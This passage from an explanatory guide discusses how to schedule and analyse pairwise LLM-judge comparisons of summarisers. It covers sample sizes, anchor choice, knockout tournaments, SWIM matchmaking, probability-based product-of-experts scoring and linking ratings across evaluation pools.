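| Round robin, both orders | 120 pairs × 2 × 100 | 24,000 |
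| One of the 16 as the anchor, both orders | 15 pairs × 2 × 100 | 3,000 |

With 32 summarisers, scoring and using an anchor each take roughly twice as many calls, but the round robin has 496 pairs and takes 99,200 calls. The schedules that take fewer calls all skip most of the direct comparisons between systems and rely on inferring the missing results from the rest.

### How many articles a comparison needs

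If a summariser wins a share p of n independent verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a win rate of 55%, the interval excludes 50% only if its margin is under 5 percentage points, which takes about 385 verdicts. Even that many verdicts would often miss a real difference. If the true win rate is 55%, the observed rate will fall below 55% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator needs

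n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

or about 785 verdicts. Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number:

| True win rate | Elo gap | Verdicts for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 785 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 |
| 64% | 100 | 100 |

Each of these verdicts should compare summaries of a different article. Repeating a comparison of the same two summaries, or swapping their order, makes the judge's preference between them more certain but doesn't show how the systems handle other articles.

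Ranking many systems also creates more chances for error. If all 16 summarisers were equally good, testing each of the 120 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce six false differences on average. To detect a 55% win rate while keeping the chance of any false difference below 5%, an evaluation would need about 1,900 verdicts per pair.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a full round robin reduces the uncertainty in the rating gap between two systems, because it also uses their results against all the others. With 16 equally strong systems and 100 verdicts per pair, the standard error of a gap falls from 35 Elo points to 12 if all the verdicts are independent. They aren't, because each summary takes part in 15 comparisons and an unusually good one may win them all, so the real error is larger than 12. A bootstrap that resamples whole articles will estimate it better.

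### Choosing an anchor

Suppose summariser P beats Q 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Q would beat an equally strong anchor 50% of the time and P would beat it 55% of the time. Against an anchor that beats Q 90% of the time, Q would win 10% of comparisons and P only 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that P is better, an evaluator would need about 785 articles for a direct comparison, 1,560 with the first anchor and 4,000 with the second. A very weak anchor would also require many articles, since P and Q would both beat it nearly every time.

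Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 22 chatbots and 750 prompts in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Five freely downloadable models judged every pair of chatbots on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then used each chatbot as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the full round robin and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The table shows four of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

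| Anchor | Position in the pool | Pairs ordered differently from the round robin, out of 231 | Kendall's correlation with human ranking | Informative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 5 | 0.51 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | Between the extremes | 6 | 0.49 | 61.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near the bottom | 20 | 0.45 | 50.9% |
| o3 | Top | 21 | 0.32 | 45.5% |

A prompt helps rank two chatbots if they get different verdicts against the anchor. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other chatbot, so those wins revealed little about the order of the rest. They still gave some information, because the judge graded each win as slight or clear.

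Without such grades, even a perfect anchor would fail to distinguish two systems in half the cases. If a share q of the systems beats the anchor on an article, the probability that one of two randomly chosen systems beats it and the other doesn't is about 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when half the systems beat the anchor and 18% when a tenth do.

Among 11 chatbots on AlpacaEval, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, a weak model. The ranking based on it ordered 11 of the 55 pairs differently from the round robin, compared with one pair for the best anchors.

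Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. In their anchor-by-anchor tables, the correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.16 to 0.30 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge (their summary table gives 0.18 to 0.31). The correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. Comparing these ranges exaggerates the role of the anchor, since 22 anchors are more likely to include an extreme case than five judges are. The standard deviation was 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and 0.07 across judges.

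In their data, the average anchor's correlation with the human ranking was within 0.015 of the round robin's for all five judges, although the round robin used 11 times as many comparisons. Neither schedule came close to the human order. The round-robin correlations were only 0.33 to 0.51, so more comparisons could not correct whatever made the judges disagree with people.

That result depends on having many prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor matched the round robin only at about 600 prompts, and with o3 as the anchor, accuracy was still well below the round robin's at 750. An evaluation with 100 articles would probably lose more accuracy by using an anchor.

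An evaluator can avoid the worst anchors by running a small pilot. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each anchor's share of informative cases from 10 prompts and as few as three chatbots, the estimates correlated above 0.86 with those from the full data. The researchers also recommend comparing every pair when there are three systems, because that takes no more calls than comparing all three with an outside anchor.

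The best anchor is of average quality among the systems being compared, so a test of three excellent summarisers needs an excellent anchor. Human-written summaries could be a poor anchor, because they beat some models so often in the 2026 study of human and model summaries.

Using any single anchor also relies heavily on transitivity, because the other systems are never compared directly with each other. Xu and colleagues found on AlpacaEval that the ranking of these systems can change with the anchor.

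### A knockout tournament on every article

Son, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Arena-Lite*, do without an anchor. Their method, originally called VARCO Arena, runs a separate knockout tournament for every prompt:

1. The program places the systems in a random bracket.
2. The judge compares the two outputs in each match, and the winner goes through to the next round.
3. After the final, the program draws a new random bracket for the next prompt.
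4. Once all the tournaments are over, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to every match.

A knockout between 16 summarisers takes 15 matches per article (8 in the first round, then 4, 2 and 1). For 100 articles, that is 1,500 calls, or 3,000 if each match is judged in both orders. One knockout finds only a winner, but the brackets are redrawn at random for each article, so over 100 articles each pair meets 12.5 times on average. Strong systems play more matches, so the ratings are most precise near the top, where a buyer usually needs precision.

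Son and colleagues tested the method on 20 leading chatbots and 500 prompts. They alternated the order of the answers between matches instead of judging each pair twice. These are the Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena's human ranking:

| Judge | One anchor | Knockout tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.933 |
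| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.089 | −0.124 |

Knockout tournaments did better than comparisons against the anchor with the five larger judges, though for GPT-4o the gain was equivalent to correcting the order of about four pairs of neighbouring chatbots in the ranking. With 250 prompts, GPT-4o did very slightly better with the anchor (0.963 against 0.960). The anchor was an early version of GPT-4, probably weaker than most of the 20 chatbots, so a better-matched one might have done as well as the knockouts.

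They also ran simulations in which knockouts won by a larger margin, but these are weaker evidence because the simulated judge's formula multiplies each system's chance of winning by the judge's accuracy. With a 90% accurate judge, two equal systems would each win 45% of the time, and neither would win the remaining 10%.

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the matches assumes that the chance of one system beating another is the same in every round, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A weak summariser reaches the final mostly on articles where it has written an unusually good summary, so its results there will make it look better than it is. The ratings may therefore understate the gaps between systems, even if they rank the systems correctly.

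### Matching systems by their current ratings

A comparison between two evenly matched systems tells an evaluator more about their ratings than a one-sided one does. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a verdict is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues use this in a schedule called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which builds a ranking one system at a time:

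1. Choose a random system to start the ranking.
2. Choose a new system at random and compare it with a random system from the ranking on every article.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry ratings.
4. Compare the new system with whichever ranked system now has the closest rating, leaving out those it has already met, and fit the ratings again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the new system has played log₂(s) matches, rounded up, where s is the number of systems already in the ranking. The minimum is one match.
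6. Add the system to the ranking and return to step 2.

A match here compares two summarisers on the whole set of articles. Adding a sixteenth summariser to a ranking of 15 takes 4 matches instead of 15. Ranking all 16 from scratch takes 46 matches instead of 120. With 100 articles and each pair of summaries judged in both orders, those 46 matches require 9,200 calls. The saving grows with the number of systems, and 64 summarisers would need 316 matches instead of 2,016.

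On AlpacaEval, SWIM's ranking matched Chatbot Arena's almost exactly as well as a full round robin's did, and both matched it better than a ranking based on the usual anchor. Xu and colleagues repeated this comparison for pools of different sizes, drawing 2,000 random samples of models for each size. They did not test SWIM with a correction for answer length.

SWIM assumes that the early ratings are good enough to choose useful opponents and that the judge can decide close matches. The second assumption can fail, and may have failed in the Swiss tournament of conference papers, where each match compared two abstracts. But a SWIM match covers hundreds of prompts, so random mistakes largely cancel out before the program picks the next opponent.

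Random mistakes may do little harm to this kind of ranking. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) also chooses pairs as results come in. In its simulations, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect when noise was moderate.

Son and colleagues found that a similar search placed new chatbots less accurately than comparing them with the top-ranked model. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the search was off by an average of 1.50 places and the simpler method by 1.37, a small difference. With GPT-4o, they report a larger difference, 1.72 to 1.39, but 1.39 must be wrong because the errors they list for the top, middle and bottom of the ranking are all at least 1.55.

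### Using the judge's probabilities

Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, reduce the number of comparisons needed by using a model's probabilities, which show how strongly it preferred the winning summary, instead of only its verdict. Their method, called product of experts, treats each comparison as an "expert" that provides a probability distribution over the gap between two summaries' scores. It multiplies these distributions together to find the set of scores that fits best.

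In the simplest version, a judge that prefers summary i to summary j with probability p_ij is suggesting that their scores differ by p_ij − 0.5. The best scores are those that minimise

the sum, over all comparisons made, of (s_i − s_j − (p_ij − 0.5))²

Suppose a judge makes only three comparisons among four summaries. It prefers A to D with probability 0.7, B to D with 0.8, and C to B with 0.6. If D's score is 0 and each score difference is the probability minus 0.5, then A scores 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.4, so C ranks first. Counting wins would leave A and C tied with one win each, and averaging the probabilities would put A first with 0.7, although A was compared only with the weakest summary.

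Liusie and colleagues tested this on SummEval, where comparing all 16 summaries of an article in both orders takes 240 calls. They picked 48 of these at random and repeated the draw 100 times. The table gives average summary-level Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The product-of-experts columns use the version based on the Bradley–Terry curve, which performed about the same as the simple one.

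| Judge | 48 calls, win rate | 48 calls, Bradley–Terry on winners | 48 calls, average probability | 48 calls, product of experts | 240 calls, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.216 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 0.268 | 0.284 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.377 | 0.393 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.297 | 0.319 | 0.311 | 0.332 | 0.377 |
| FlanT5 3B | 0.341 | 0.366 | 0.384 | 0.426 | 0.443 |
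| FlanT5 11B | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.347 | 0.385 | 0.405 |

With a fifth of the calls, the product of experts kept 88% to 96% of the full correlation. Comparing the two summaries whose gap is currently least certain, instead of picking pairs at random, raised the correlation by another 0.005 to 0.008. In the simple version, the choice depends only on which pairs the judge has already seen, so an evaluator can plan every comparison in advance.

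When there are many texts to rank, a much smaller share of the possible pairs needs to be compared. With 1,056 stories, the rankings had mostly settled after about 10 comparisons per story, roughly 2% of all possible pairs.

The method can also correct for position bias without showing each pair in both orders. Llama 2 7B gave whichever text came first an average probability of 0.78, so the evaluator can subtract 0.78 instead of 0.5 in the formula. For the same number of calls, this worked about as well as asking in both orders. This correction assumes that the bias is the same for every pair, but Anand found that it varied widely between systems.

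At 48 calls per article, comparing 16 summarisers on 100 articles takes 4,800 calls. If the evaluator chose different pairs for each article and used both orders, each pair of systems would still be compared on about 20 articles. Liusie and colleagues measured agreement only on individual texts, so it is uncertain how well the method would rank whole systems. They also tested only small models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The method needs the judge's probabilities and assumes that greater confidence reflects a bigger difference in quality.

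### Checking the leaders directly

An evaluator who chooses a schedule with fewer comparisons can use some of the saved calls to check the order of the top systems, which matters most. After ranking 16 summarisers against an anchor, comparing the top three with one another on 100 new articles, in both orders, takes 600 more calls. The articles should be new because the top three may have ranked highly partly by luck on the old ones. If the direct results contradict the ranking and the difference is too large to be chance, the evaluator should trust them over the results inferred through the anchor.

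### Comparing ratings from different pools

Suppose one team rates summariser A at 1100 and another team rates summariser D at 1200. These ratings don't show which summariser is better, because each team chose its own zero point and each rating depends on the other systems in that team's pool.

A system that appears in both pools can link them. If B has a rating of 1000 in the first pool and 1150 in the second, subtracting 150 from every rating in the second puts D at 1050, below A. But this conclusion depends entirely on B, so if B's rating in the second pool is 40 points too high by chance, D's converted rating will be 40 points too low.

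A second shared system provides a check on the alignment. If B leads C by 100 points in one pool and by 200 in the other, no single shift can align the two sets of ratings. The second team's judge may exaggerate differences, as some of the judges in *JuStRank* did, or its articles may separate the two systems better. Rescaling could correct a uniform exaggeration, but not a difference in the styles the judges prefer. The safest course is to keep the old summaries and have one judge compare them with the new summaries of the same articles.

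A common anchor links pools automatically, which is one reason public benchmarks use one. Two teams that test their systems against the same anchor outputs, using the same prompts and judge, can compare their win rates without exchanging summaries. Keeping the same anchor eventually conflicts with the advice to choose one near the middle of the pool, because systems improve until they beat it almost every time. When a benchmark changes its anchor, its operators can preserve the link by running several existing systems against both the old and new anchors.
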